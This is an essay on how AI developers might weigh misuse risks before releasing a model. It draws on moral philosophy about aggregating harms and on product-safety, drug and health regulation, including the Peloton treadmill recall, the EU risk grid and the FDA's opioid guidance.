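Distributional weights make a poor victim's loss count for more, but the weighted losses still go into one total. If enough people gain a little from a model, their gains can outweigh a hospital patient's death, however large the patient's weight. Some philosophers reject this justification because nobody receives the total, and each user gains only perhaps an hour a week while the patient dies. They think a developer must be able to justify a release to each person it endangers individually.

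### Against adding up harms

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagines someone with a limited supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need a fifth each. Taurek denies that anyone has a duty to save the five, though most people would. If David owned the drug and took it himself, Taurek thinks he would wrong nobody. If the others told him that five deaths are worse than one, he could ask "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and none of the five would lose more than one life. Taurek then asks why a friend of David's who owned the drug should have a duty that David didn't. If he had no reason to prefer anyone, Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance.

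*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) quotes a similar thought from C. S. Lewis, that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody feels twice the pain.

Few people fully accept Taurek's view. If he is right, a developer has no stronger moral reason to adopt a safeguard that would save 20 hospital patients than one that would save a single patient elsewhere. The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that an outcome can be worse without being worse for any particular person. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explains one of her examples, in which Jim gets a headache whenever Joe's goes away. The swap is worse for Jim and better for Joe, but an impartial observer would say that the world is about as good as before. The same observer can say that it is worse if Jim and Joe both die than if only Joe does. A third person's death would be just as bad as Joe's if that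 person would lose as much, so two deaths are worse than one.

Under T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, actions must be justifiable to each person. An action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People can object only on their own behalf, so the comparison is between the strongest individual complaint on each side. The number of people who share a complaint doesn't count, except perhaps to break a tie. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells Scanlon's best-known example. Jones, who works in a television transmitter room, has had an accident and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would mean interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but none has a complaint anywhere near as strong as Jones's, so the broadcast has to be interrupted.

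Taken strictly, though, this method would require saving one person's life over saving a million people from losing both legs. Kamm and, in 2014, Alex Voorhoeve defended a compromise called limited aggregation, under which harms add up only if each is serious enough compared with the worst harm on the other side. Voorhoeve's test is whether a person may protect their own interest rather than save a stranger's life. A person may refuse to give up a leg to save a stranger, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death. Headaches don't count against a death at all, because no one may let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

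Suppose a developer can add only one more safeguard, against either misuse B, the fraud that takes $2,000 from each of 200,000 people, or misuse C, the ransomware attacks that kill 20 hospital patients a year. Equal counting slightly favoured stopping the fraud, at $400 million against $380 million for the ransomware. Under limited aggregation, the developer must ask whether someone may let a stranger die to keep $2,000. Most people would probably say no if the victim has comfortable savings. In that case, even 200 million such thefts would count for nothing against the deaths. A victim who would lose a home or go without medicine has a stronger claim, and many such claims might outweigh a death. So the developer needs to know how the thefts affect victims' lives, which the dollar total doesn't measure.

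The same test applies to benefits. A million users who each gain $1,000 a year could in theory compensate the hospital victims and still be better off, but a gain of $1,000 is no more serious for each user than a theft is for its victim. Under limited aggregation, a developer that knew which patients would die could not justify their deaths by the users' gains.

### Judging the risk beforehand

A developer doesn't know who will die, and this changes the argument. Suppose the fraud victims and the hospital patients come from the same group of 400,000 people, each with a 1 in 2 chance of losing $2,000 and a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying. The fraud costs each person $1,000 on average, and at $14 million per life, the risk of death is equivalent to a $700 loss. Leaving aside the damage to the hospitals, everyone in the group would rather the developer stopped the fraud. Limited aggregation seems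 to favour stopping the hospital attacks instead, which none of the people it is meant to protect would choose.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, argues that contractualists should respect those wishes. The view has the name ex ante contractualism, because it judges each person's complaint by their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger describes Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless someone produces a vaccine, and there are three to choose from:

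- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each one with a paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names the doctors already know.

If full health is worth 10 to a child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then Vaccine 1 gives her 8 and Vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so doctors who choose Vaccine 2 can tell each family that they did what was best for their child. Doctors who choose Vaccine 3 can't say this to the 1,000 families whose children it would not protect. Frick therefore prefers Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3, even though Vaccines 2 and 3 lead to about the same number of deaths.

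Misuse A, the attack with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 20,000 people, could reach anyone in the world.

| | A: attack that could kill 20,000 | C: attacks on hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 8 billion | 400,000 |
| Average deaths per year | 2 | 20 |
| Each person's yearly chance of death | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| Cost of that risk to each person, at $14 million per life | About a third of a cent | $700 |
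| Chance that someone dies this year | 1 in 10,000 | Certain |

Someone who judges risk beforehand has almost no objection to A, because even a gain of one cent a year from the model would give a person reason to accept the risk. The patients in C bear a risk 200,000 times as high, and a patient who gets nothing from the model has a real complaint.

Whether that complaint stops the release depends on how strict the rule is. Frick would compare it with the strongest complaint against withholding the model. A user who would lose $1,000 a year without it may have a stronger complaint than a patient whose risk is valued at $700, so Frick's method might allow the release. A stricter contractualist could allow a risky activity only if nobody can expect to be worse off because of it. The developer would then have to give every patient about $700 of benefits, for example through better care, or reduce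 the risk until the benefits covered it.

A fixed limit on individual risk is simpler and avoids putting a price on anyone's life. With a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, the developer would have to cut the hospital deaths from 20 a year to 4, however much users gained. A's risk would be well below the limit.

### How a tiny risk to everyone can permit a catastrophe

A would also pass if the attack would kill 8 million people, again with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. That is 800 expected deaths a year, 40 times as many as from the hospital attacks. But each person's risk would be only 1 in 10 million a year, a cost of $1.40 at the same value of life. If the model gave everyone $2 of benefits a year, nobody would have a complaint beforehand.

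A lower limit doesn't remove the problem. Britain's nuclear regulator broadly accepts a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million for each person. Applied to 8 billion people, that limit would allow an average of 8,000 deaths a year. It would also allow a 1 in a million chance each year that everyone dies at once, since each person's risk is the same in both cases. Anyone who thinks that chance of extinction is worse than 8,000 separate deaths a year needs a reason other than the risk to each person.

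A related difficulty arises in another of Frick's examples, in which a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on making the mine safer for 100 others, whose risk of a fatal accident would fall from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average, but no single miner would gain as much from it as the trapped man would from a rescue, so Frick would rescue him. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average. Frick concedes that his theory goes too far in still favoring the rescue, and that the greater loss of life should count as well. A developer could make the same concession for catastrophes. As Rüger points out, though, a theory adds little if people can appeal to the total loss of life whenever it gives the wrong answer.

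### Judging by the person who will lose

Scanlon originally took the opposite approach, known as ex post contractualism, which gives full weight to the complaint of whoever ends up worst off. He later changed his mind and credited Frick. Michael Otsuka still thinks that contractualists should take the eventual victim's side, and Steuwer describes three cases that Otsuka uses to test the idea. In each, a government has to deal with a comet carrying a deadly pathogen. It can do so safely except that Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, will lose a leg. Or it can spare Bob and put 40 million Californians at risk:

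- In *Dust*, the side effect kills exactly one Californian, who has a rare genetic predisposition.
- In *Wheel*, a giant roulette wheel picks one Californian to die.
- In *Guns*, each Californian separately faces a 1 in 40 million chance of death, so there is a 63% chance that at least one dies.

Each Californian faces the same tiny risk in all three cases, so someone who judged by those risks beforehand would spare Bob's leg. Otsuka thinks Bob should lose the leg in *Dust* and *Wheel*, because someone will die otherwise, and not knowing who makes no moral difference.

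Steuwer takes a position between Frick's and Otsuka's. The Californian in *Dust* has a full complaint because the gene already determines who will die, but nobody in *Wheel* has one, because nothing yet determines who will die. Hospital patients fit neither case exactly. Some hospitals already run obsolete software, which makes their patients a bit like the person with the gene, but criminals haven't yet chosen which of those hospitals to attack.

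*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) argues that it can be irrational to judge a choice by each person's prospects beforehand. In its example, two boys, Adam and Bill, are going blind, and a stranger called Teresa can give them one of two medicines. The first leaves both boys with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each on a scale where perfect sight is worth 1. The second gives one boy, chosen at random, perfect sight and leaves the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65. This gamble has an expected value of 0.825 for each boy, so each has reason to want it. But suppose Teresa thinks it would be wrong to leave either boy with 0.65 so that the other can have perfect sight. She then knows that she would refuse the gamble if she learned its outcome, whichever boy it favoured, so she should refuse it now.

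In C, a developer knows that 20 patients will die if it releases the model, but not which ones. If it would refuse to release the model knowing their names, it should also refuse without knowing them. It might still release the model if it knew the names, for instance if the model would also save 30 other patients. But if the model's only benefit was convenience for its users, the developer would find it hard to justify the deaths to the 20 patients.

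The argument doesn't settle A. A developer that knew whether the attack would happen this year would release the model if it wouldn't, which is true in 9,999 years out of 10,000, and withhold it otherwise. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their argument implies nothing when full information could lead to different decisions, or when everyone does well or badly together, as in an attack that killed everyone. A developer could therefore accept their argument, refuse to release a model because of the hospital attacks, and still not know whether a risk of extinction is acceptable.

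Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should imagine "whoever ends up worst off" as a person with a complaint, and reduce that complaint by the chance that nobody is harmed. In A, this person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, which is 400,000 times the risk to any named individual. This keeps the victim's point of view and makes A much more serious than it is when judged by each individual's risk. But the complaint would be just as strong if the attack killed one person instead of 20,000. To treat the larger attack as worse, the developer has to count the people who share the complaint. Both camps therefore end up relying on numbers, which Taurek wanted to avoid.

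### When ignorance lowers the risk

Rüger has a different objection to judging beforehand. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at one box with ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but leave the people inside slightly disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. If disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. If you judge beforehand, you should therefore let the person in the weak box die. Rüger can't see why it should matter whether the glass is transparent.

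A developer could meet a limit on individual risk more easily by knowing less about whom its release would harm. Suppose the 20 deaths would occur among the 400,000 patients of hospitals with weak defences. Each of those patients faces a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is above a limit of 1 in 100,000. A developer that doesn't know which hospitals have weak defences might average the deaths over 40 million patients instead. The individual risk it calculates would then be 1 in 2 million, well under the limit, although the same 20 people would die.

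Frick partly answers this. He thinks ignorance is an excuse only when finding out would cost more than can justifiably be required. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that Teresa obviously should find out which boy would lose if she could do so easily and at no cost. A survey of hospital software would cost money, but not a prohibitive amount. A developer that wants to rely on individual risk should probably have to pay for one and calculate the risk for the most exposed group it can reasonably identify.

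### Consent without a universal veto

Almost nothing would be allowed if imposing a risk required the consent of everyone exposed to it. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, imagines people who can see in advance how a policy will turn out for them. Those who will die from it will reject it, because few people would give up their lives so that others could have a new bridge or avoid chickenpox. Driving and construction would also have to stop.

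Judging beforehand avoids this result, but Fried thinks it concedes too much. People who don't know their fate will mostly choose the policy that gives them the best prospects. If everyone has similar prospects, that is roughly the policy with the largest total benefit, so the contractualist ends up with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes the same dilemma. Fried concludes that any workable rule for everyday risks must sometimes let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one.

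This seems right about driving but less convincing about hospital ransomware. Fried's reasoning depends on risks and benefits being spread fairly evenly. She accepts that there are exceptions but thinks they are unusual for bodily harm, mainly because we seldom know who is at higher risk or can't act on the information. With misuse, we sometimes do know. Patients at poorly defended hospitals face more danger than most people, and they aren't especially likely to gain the most from a new model. Here, asking what each person can accept beforehand gives a different answer from adding up harms and benefits.

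The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a condition weaker than a veto, under which people may be exposed to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another without needing permission from everyone on the road, but each of them also gets to drive.

People who never use a model don't endanger anyone with it, so the exchange of risk that makes driving fair is missing. They may still benefit, as a patient would if a hospital used the model to repair its software or researchers used it to find a treatment. That could satisfy the condition, provided the benefits reach this patient and are large enough to make up for the added danger. If the hospital can't afford the tools or has nobody to run them, the patient carries the risk for other people's benefit and the condition fails. A developer might reply that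 AI as a whole has made the patient better off. But counting benefits that broadly would allow almost any risk, including ones the developer could cheaply have avoided.

Compensation could be part of a fair system, but contractualists disagree about whether their theory can require it. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why society owes anything to the victims of useful but risky activities. In C, if the developer justified the risk to each patient by pointing to good prospects, that justification still holds after one of them dies. The patient's family had the same prospects as everyone else and was unlucky. The developer would owe them something only for a further reason, such as fairness between those who benefited from the risk and those it harmed.

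### Who decides, and what the public would accept

At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the release decisions and company bodies oversee them, while hospital patients have no vote on them. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the US regulator decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen, so an aircraft maker can't set its own limit. Passengers don't vote on the limit either, but they can vote for the government that appoints the regulator.

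It is also hard to consent to a risk that nobody has stated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer a score of 7% for how it sets its risk tolerance, because the company left that tolerance implicit in its capability thresholds. The evaluators wanted the company to state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

Surveys give some idea of what people would say if companies asked. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports on a 2025 survey of 933 Australians:

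- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
- 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

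Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million. A patient in C therefore faces the same yearly risk as someone who takes 1,500 flights, while A adds less than a hundredth of the risk of one flight. If the respondents wanted each person to be as safe as an airline passenger, C would fail and A would pass. But many said they would give up large personal benefits to avoid a small chance of a disaster, which suggests that a limit on individual risk alone wouldn't satisfy them.

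These answers need careful interpretation because the questions concern AI in general, including dangers other than misuse, and people find it hard to picture the difference between 5% and 0.5%. They also show that the public is divided, since half refused the 1% risk and the rest did not. Opinion is becoming more cautious, at least in Australia. In a poll for the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% said that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, up from 52% in 2024, though the question didn't cover how much risk would be acceptable.

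In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will drive an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median among a group of forecasters with strong track records was 70%. An event that kills 50 people is much smaller than what most of the Australians probably had in mind, so the two sets of figures don't conflict directly. Still, hardly anyone has asked the public whether it would accept an event that the median expert considers more likely than not.

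Standards for managing AI risk already tell organisations to identify the people they affect. In one example from Ziosi and colleagues, the people affected by self-driving cars include pedestrians and disability advocates as well as passengers. Methods for involving such people remain limited, and organisations seldom use the ones that exist. Some researchers have proposed that the public help set risk thresholds, for instance through panels of people with different interests.

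A panel would work better for C than for A. In C, patients' groups could find out what a risk of 1 in 20,000 would mean for the people they represent, ask for safeguards or compensation, and refuse if the offer was too low. They would also have a reason to ask which hospitals were most exposed, which the developer might prefer not to know. A exposes everyone on earth, so no panel could represent them all, and most of them live in countries whose governments have no authority over the company.

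## How product safety regulators count victims

Neither hospital patients nor the neighbours of someone who buys a dangerous treadmill have a say over the release of an AI model or the sale of the treadmill. But for consumer products, a government agency can overrule the company. American and European agencies don't require a risk of mass casualties before they do this, and the risk of one serious injury can be enough to take a product off the market.

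### Unreasonable risk in American law

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, companies that make, import, distribute or sell a consumer product must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if the product breaches a safety standard, creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, or has a defect that could create a "substantial product hazard" (CPSC, 2019).

To decide whether a risk is unreasonable, a company considers how useful the product is, how exposed consumers are to the danger, and how severe and likely an injury would be. It also considers whether it could remove the danger and whether safer designs exist. An injury counts as serious if it needs stitches or keeps someone off work or school for more than a day. Companies should report an unreasonable risk of serious injury before anyone gets hurt.

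A product can be defective even if the factory made it exactly as planned. One of the CPSC's examples is a kite made of material that conducts electricity, which could electrocute someone if it caught on a power line. Another is a power tool with inadequate warnings, which is defective even if nobody has reported an injury. A knife is not defective merely because it is sharp, since it needs to be sharp to be useful.

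A company that finds a defect then has to judge whether it could create a substantial hazard. The act lists three factors:

- Pattern of defect: what causes the fault, such as the design or the instructions, and under what conditions it appears.
- Number of defective products sold, including how many consumers still have.
- Severity of the risk: how serious an injury would be, how likely it is, or both. Here the CPSC considers reported injuries, foreseeable misuse and whether the people exposed include children, the elderly or disabled people.

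Any one of these three factors can be enough. "Even one defective product" can create a substantial hazard if the injury would be serious or is likely to happen. CPSC's *Scope and finding* (2023) keeps the same factors. If the CPSC finds a substantial hazard, it can order the company to warn the public and to repair the product, replace it or refund the price.

The act gives no formula for combining the factors, which leaves much to the CPSC's judgement. The American approach counts a product's usefulness, so it partly resembles weighing a model's harms against its benefits. A developer might compare its model to a knife, since the ability to find security holes helps both defenders and attackers. Unlike a knife maker, who can't make a blade that cuts bread but not people, the developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can restrict who uses it. Under the CPSC's test, the availability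 of a safer design weighs against a company that didn't use it.

### One death and 125,000 treadmills

In March 2021 Peloton announced that a child had died in an accident with the Tread+, a treadmill it had sold since September 2018. On 17 April the CPSC, which by then knew of 39 incidents, told people with small children at home to stop using the machine. It believed that at least one accident had happened while a parent was running, so locking the treadmill after use would not have prevented it.

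Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading". It argued that the treadmill was safe if owners followed the instructions, which told them to keep children and pets away. Its refusal to recall the treadmill was unusual, according to CBS News' *Peloton Recalls All Treadmills After Child's Death, 70 Injuries*. Within three weeks, the company changed its mind and admitted a mistake.

By the recall on 5 May, a six-year-old had died and Peloton had received 72 other reports of people, pets or objects being pulled under the Tread+ treadmill. Of these, 29 involved injuries to children, including broken bones and deep abrasions, according to CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021). The recall covered about 125,000 treadmills, for which buyers had paid roughly $537 million. Peloton offered to refund buyers in full or move the machine to a room that children couldn't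 enter.

The death of a child on a Peloton treadmill would fall far below any lab's severity floor. The child was also not the customer, since Peloton said the machine was not for anyone under 16. The Consumer Product Safety Commission still counted the children who were harmed, because children will predictably be near a treadmill in a family home, whatever the manual says.

### The European risk grid

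The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe in normal and reasonably foreseeable use. Assessors must consider vulnerable consumers, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out how national authorities assess a risk, and the authorities share their findings through the Safety Gate alert system.

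An assessor first describes a harm scenario, a chain of up to five steps from the product's fault to an injury, starting with an intended user who uses the product in a foreseeable way. The assessor then rates the injury from 1 to 4, mainly by how far the victim can recover:

- Level 1 needs only first aid.
- Level 2 may need a hospital visit but heals more or less completely within six months.
- Level 3 normally means a hospital stay, and affects the victim for more than six months or permanently.
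- Level 4 is or could be fatal, or causes more than about 10% disability.

The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *EU Injury Severity Rating Table*, which reproduces an earlier version of the method, says that authorities can justifiably put more effort into preventing irreversible harm than temporary discomfort. Supporters of severity floors also appeal to irreversibility, but on the European scale a single death is irreversible enough for the top level.

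Next, the assessor estimates the chance of each step during the product's lifetime, multiplies the chances together and looks up the result:

| Chance over the product's lifetime | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 2 | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
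| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Below 1 in 1 million | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose a European authority had assessed the Tread+ this way before the recall. Say there is a 1 in 10 chance that a child ever reaches the back of a given machine while the belt is moving, and a 1 in 50 chance that the belt then pulls the child under. Both figures are invented. Of the 30 children reported hurt or killed, one died, which suggests 1 in 30 for the last step:

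1/10 × 1/50 × 1/30 = 1/15,000

That is a high risk for a level 4 injury. In a second scenario, the child breaks a bone that heals within six months. The chance of this is about 1 in 500, and the risk is also high. The authority would use the highest risk level from any scenario rather than add the scenarios together, so a product with ten separate medium risks would still be rated medium risk.

The risk level depends heavily on which households the assessor considers. In homes with young children, the chance that a child reaches the moving belt might be 1 in 3, which would make the chance of a death 1 in 4,500 and the risk serious. Based only on the accident record of one death among 125,000 machines, the risk would be medium. However, the method covers a product's whole lifetime, and no machine had yet been on sale for three years.

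In some cases, authorities may presume that a risk is serious without calculating it. Several of these cases concern children, such as small parts that come off toys for under-threes, drawstrings around the neck of young children's clothes, and highly flammable nightwear. A voluntary recall is also enough, so the Tread+ would have qualified automatically after 5 May. Authorities also presume a serious risk when a product is likely to cause level 3 or 4 harm and its users can't reasonably be expected to protect themselves. This accounts for weak defences without a distributional weight, by making it easier to find a product dangerous when its victims can't protect themselves.

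The number of units sold does not affect the risk level. A heater that endangers 1,000 families gets the same rating as one that endangers a million if each family faces the same danger. The method is therefore closer to a limit on individual risk than to a count of expected deaths. American officials do consider the number sold.

### Foreseeable misuse

Peloton blamed owners who ignored its instructions. Manufacturers often make this argument, and Robert Adler and Andrew Popper (2019) reject it in *The Misuse of Product Misuse*. They argue that if a maker could reasonably have foreseen how people would use its product, it should not escape liability or regulation just because it intended a different use. The CPSC has explicitly considered misuse and its foreseeability when identifying defects since it revised its rules in 2006. The earlier list of factors mentioned neither (Federal Register,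 2006).

Courts don't expect companies to foresee every misuse. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, an article in *In Compliance Magazine*, describes one court's test of whether a use was so unusual that the average consumer couldn't expect the product to withstand it. Courts have found it foreseeable that teenagers would pour cologne on a candle to scent it, but not that someone would throw a beer bottle at a utility pole. In a statement on how the CPSC should identify defects, one official argued that adults bear some responsibility for their own behaviour, and that a seller may have no duty to prevent misuse that is very unusual and costly to avoid.

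These cases mostly concern careless or eccentric users, not criminals who attack hospitals. Still, an AI developer would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable, because it writes threat models that describe these attacks and publishes reports on criminals who have used its products. It would do better to argue that preventing the misuse costs too much, or that the criminal is responsible. The argument about responsibility may matter a great deal in a lawsuit, where a court decides who pays, but it matters less before a release, when the developer is estimating how many people will get hurt.

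### Opioids and people who were never patients

Drug regulation is closer to AI release decisions than treadmill regulation is. The US Food and Drug Administration decides before a drug goes on sale, as an AI developer does before a release, and people divert some drugs to uses that harm others. For a long time, though, the FDA generally reviewed opioid painkillers like any other medicine, by comparing benefits and risks for patients who took them as the label directed.

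The FDA had already made exceptions for other drugs by considering harm to people other than the patient. In 2009 it learned that children were suffering serious side effects after touching the skin of adults who used testosterone gel. It required a prominent warning and a guide for users, its first safety programme of this type designed only to protect someone other than the patient. The National Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017) cites this case as evidence that the FDA already had the legal power to consider such people in its decisions on opioids.

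The FDA had commissioned that report as part of a 2016 plan to account for the risks to other people who obtain opioids, according to the National Academies. A week before the report came out, the maker of the opioid Opana ER withdrew the drug at the FDA's request. Medical Xpress (2017) traces the withdrawal to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C in southern Indiana, where people had shared needles to inject the pills.

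The committee wanted the FDA to identify every relevant outcome of an approval, including effects on families, crime and the heroin market, then put numbers on them where possible and compare them on a common scale. For example, it said that approving an opioid that would cause 500 overdose deaths a year might be excellent policy if it reduced deaths from all other opioids by 5,000. Counted this way, the approval would save a net 4,500 lives a year, even though some of the 500 might otherwise have lived.

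But the committee did not think the FDA should decide based on the national total alone. A decision that was best for the country could still create "unacceptable problems" in places made vulnerable by poverty, unemployment or established trafficking routes. The committee also wanted the FDA to look separately at groups such as pregnant women and people with mental illness. The report doesn't specify how large a local problem must be to outweigh a national gain.

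The FDA took up much of this advice in its draft guidance *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019). In it, the agency considers misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among patients and "nonpatients", including children, teenagers and visitors in the patient's home. It asks drug companies to identify groups for whom the risks may outweigh the benefits, and to submit evidence on how people misuse similar drugs, from sources such as emergency departments, poison control centres, the police and internet forums. An AI developer could similarly report, before each release, how people had misused its previous model and whom they had hurt.

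Companies should also consider whether a safeguard could make things worse. People who can no longer crush a pill to snort it may inject it instead, which is more dangerous. A model's safeguards could similarly drive criminals from a service that the developer monitors to downloaded models that nobody monitors.

The guidance shares two weaknesses with AI frameworks. First, the FDA compares a new opioid's effect on public health with that of painkillers already on the market, so each new approval could look acceptable while total harm grew. The committee had proposed regular monitoring after approval, which would help catch this. Second, the FDA uses a qualitative table instead of the common scale the committee wanted, so its staff must judge how much pain relief for patients justifies an overdose by a patient's teenage son. The guidance is also not binding, and the latest version of FDA's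 *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026), dated May 2026, was still a draft.

### A model on the European grid

The European method handles catastrophes poorly, as applying it to an AI model shows. Suppose people use a model for 18 months, and in that time it allows misuse A, the attack with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 20,000 people, and misuse C, the ransomware attacks that kill 20 hospital patients a year. A death is a level 4 harm in both cases, but the assessor has to decide whether to calculate the chance that the model leads to at least one death or to a particular person's death.

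| | Misuse A | Misuse C |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model leads to any death | 1 in 6,667: serious | Practically certain: serious |
| Chance for each exposed person | 1 in 2.7 billion: low | 1 in 13,333: high |

The choice hardly matters for treadmills, since each machine endangers one household, but one AI model can endanger everybody. The severity scale stops at a single death, so C never ranks below A whichever way the assessor calculates, even though A would kill 20,000 people at once. The grid would therefore be a poor guide to engineered pathogens. Product regulators can manage with such a scale because the harm their products can do has a known limit. A treadmill might kill one child, or conceivably two, and even a fault in every Tread+ would hurt people one household at a time.

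Misuse B, the fraud against 200,000 people, would count for little under these rules. The American tests described above concern injury and death, and the European method covers property and economic transactions only for products under certain other EU laws. A developer that copied product safety law would protect even a single person from physical harm but could overlook people who lost their savings.

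A regulator of AI models would also have less evidence. Peloton's customers knew which machine had hurt their child and could report it, whereas a hospital hit by ransomware usually can't tell which model the criminals used, or whether they used one. Developers should still estimate the harm without such records, since the CPSC would call a power tool defective before anyone got hurt. But it is harder for an outsider without records to prove a developer wrong, as the CPSC in effect proved Peloton wrong when it published its count of accidents.

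A developer also can't recall downloaded weights the way Peloton could recall its treadmills. A regulator that expects to correct mistakes after a sale can tolerate approving some products that turn out to be dangerous. The FDA's practice of deciding beforehand is the better model for a release that nobody can reverse.

The FDA has also dealt with a harm that has no obvious ceiling and can't be recalled. Farmers gave animals antibiotics to make them grow faster, which encouraged resistant bacteria that can infect people who never took the drug. In 1977 the FDA announced plans to withdraw approval for penicillin and tetracycline in livestock, but it struggled for decades to find conclusive evidence of a risk to humans. In 2003 it decided that, even without full proof of harm, it could not conclude that the practice was safe. It told companies applying for new animal antibiotics to show "reasonable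 certainty of no harm to human health". Misuse C would fail that standard, since patients die every year. A developer might argue that misuse A passes, because the attack almost certainly won't happen in any given year. A regulator would then have to decide how much certainty to require when 20,000 lives are at stake.

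## How public health and industrial safety regulators count victims

Agencies that regulate medicines, air pollution and chemical plants have to compare harms to thousands of people, and several have published the numbers they use. Consumer product regulators seldom have to decide how many deaths to accept, because a faulty product such as a treadmill hurts one household at a time.

### Equal health gains

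The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which treatments the health service in England should pay for. It measures health gains in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in a state that people rate half as good is half a QALY. By default, NICE gives a QALY the same value whoever gains it, so a patient's income makes no difference.

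Counting QALYs instead of deaths changes how the invented misuses compare. C, the ransomware attacks on hospitals, causes 20 expected deaths a year, and A, the attack that could kill 20,000 people, causes 2. Suppose the hospital patients who die, many of them old and already ill, lose 5 QALYs each, and the victims of A lose an average of 35. The expected loss is then 100 QALYs a year from C and 70 from A, so C is about 1.4 times as bad as A, rather than ten times. Critics of QALYs object to this because saving someone who is old or disabled produces fewer QALYs. A developer that counted only QALYs would therefore have less reason to protect a geriatric ward than a school.

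NICE (2022) made an exception for severe illness. Analysts estimate patients' loss by subtracting the QALYs they can expect under existing care from those they could expect without the illness. *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* (Wailoo, 2024) describes the method in detail. If the loss is large enough, NICE multiplies the QALY gains from a new treatment by 1.2 or 1.7. The middle band below appears in OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales*.

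| Future health lost under existing care | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Less than 12 QALYs and less than 85% | 1 |
| 12 to 18 QALYs, or 85% to 95% | 1.2 |
| At least 18 QALYs, or at least 95% | 1.7 |

If the two measures give different multipliers, the higher one applies. A child who could have expected 24 QALYs but will have 10 loses 14, which qualifies for a multiplier of 1.2 even though it is only 58% of the total. An 85-year-old woman who could have expected 5 QALYs but will have 0.2 loses only 4.8, but that is 96% of her remaining health, so her multiplier is 1.7. A treatment for her that cost £45,000 per QALY would count as if it cost about £26,500.

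The multipliers don't increase the health service's budget, so when it pays for an expensive new treatment, other patients lose care, and NICE doesn't know which ones. The multipliers replaced an older rule that favoured people near the end of life. NICE monitors the average weight to check that it stays close to the average under that rule.

Anyone killed by misuse loses 100% of their remaining health, so a developer that borrowed these multipliers would weight every death by 1.7. This would not change the comparison between A and C, but deaths would count for more relative to lesser injuries, such as the pain of a patient whose hospital postpones their operation.

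### Protecting the most sensitive people

The Clean Air Act requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common pollutants to levels "requisite to protect the public health", with an "adequate margin of safety" (quoted in D.C. Circuit, 2002). According to the National Research Council's *Air Quality Management in the United States* (2004), the limits should protect the most sensitive groups, which for ozone include children with asthma. The EPA sets these limits without considering cost (Congressional Research Service, *Air Quality Standards*, 2002).

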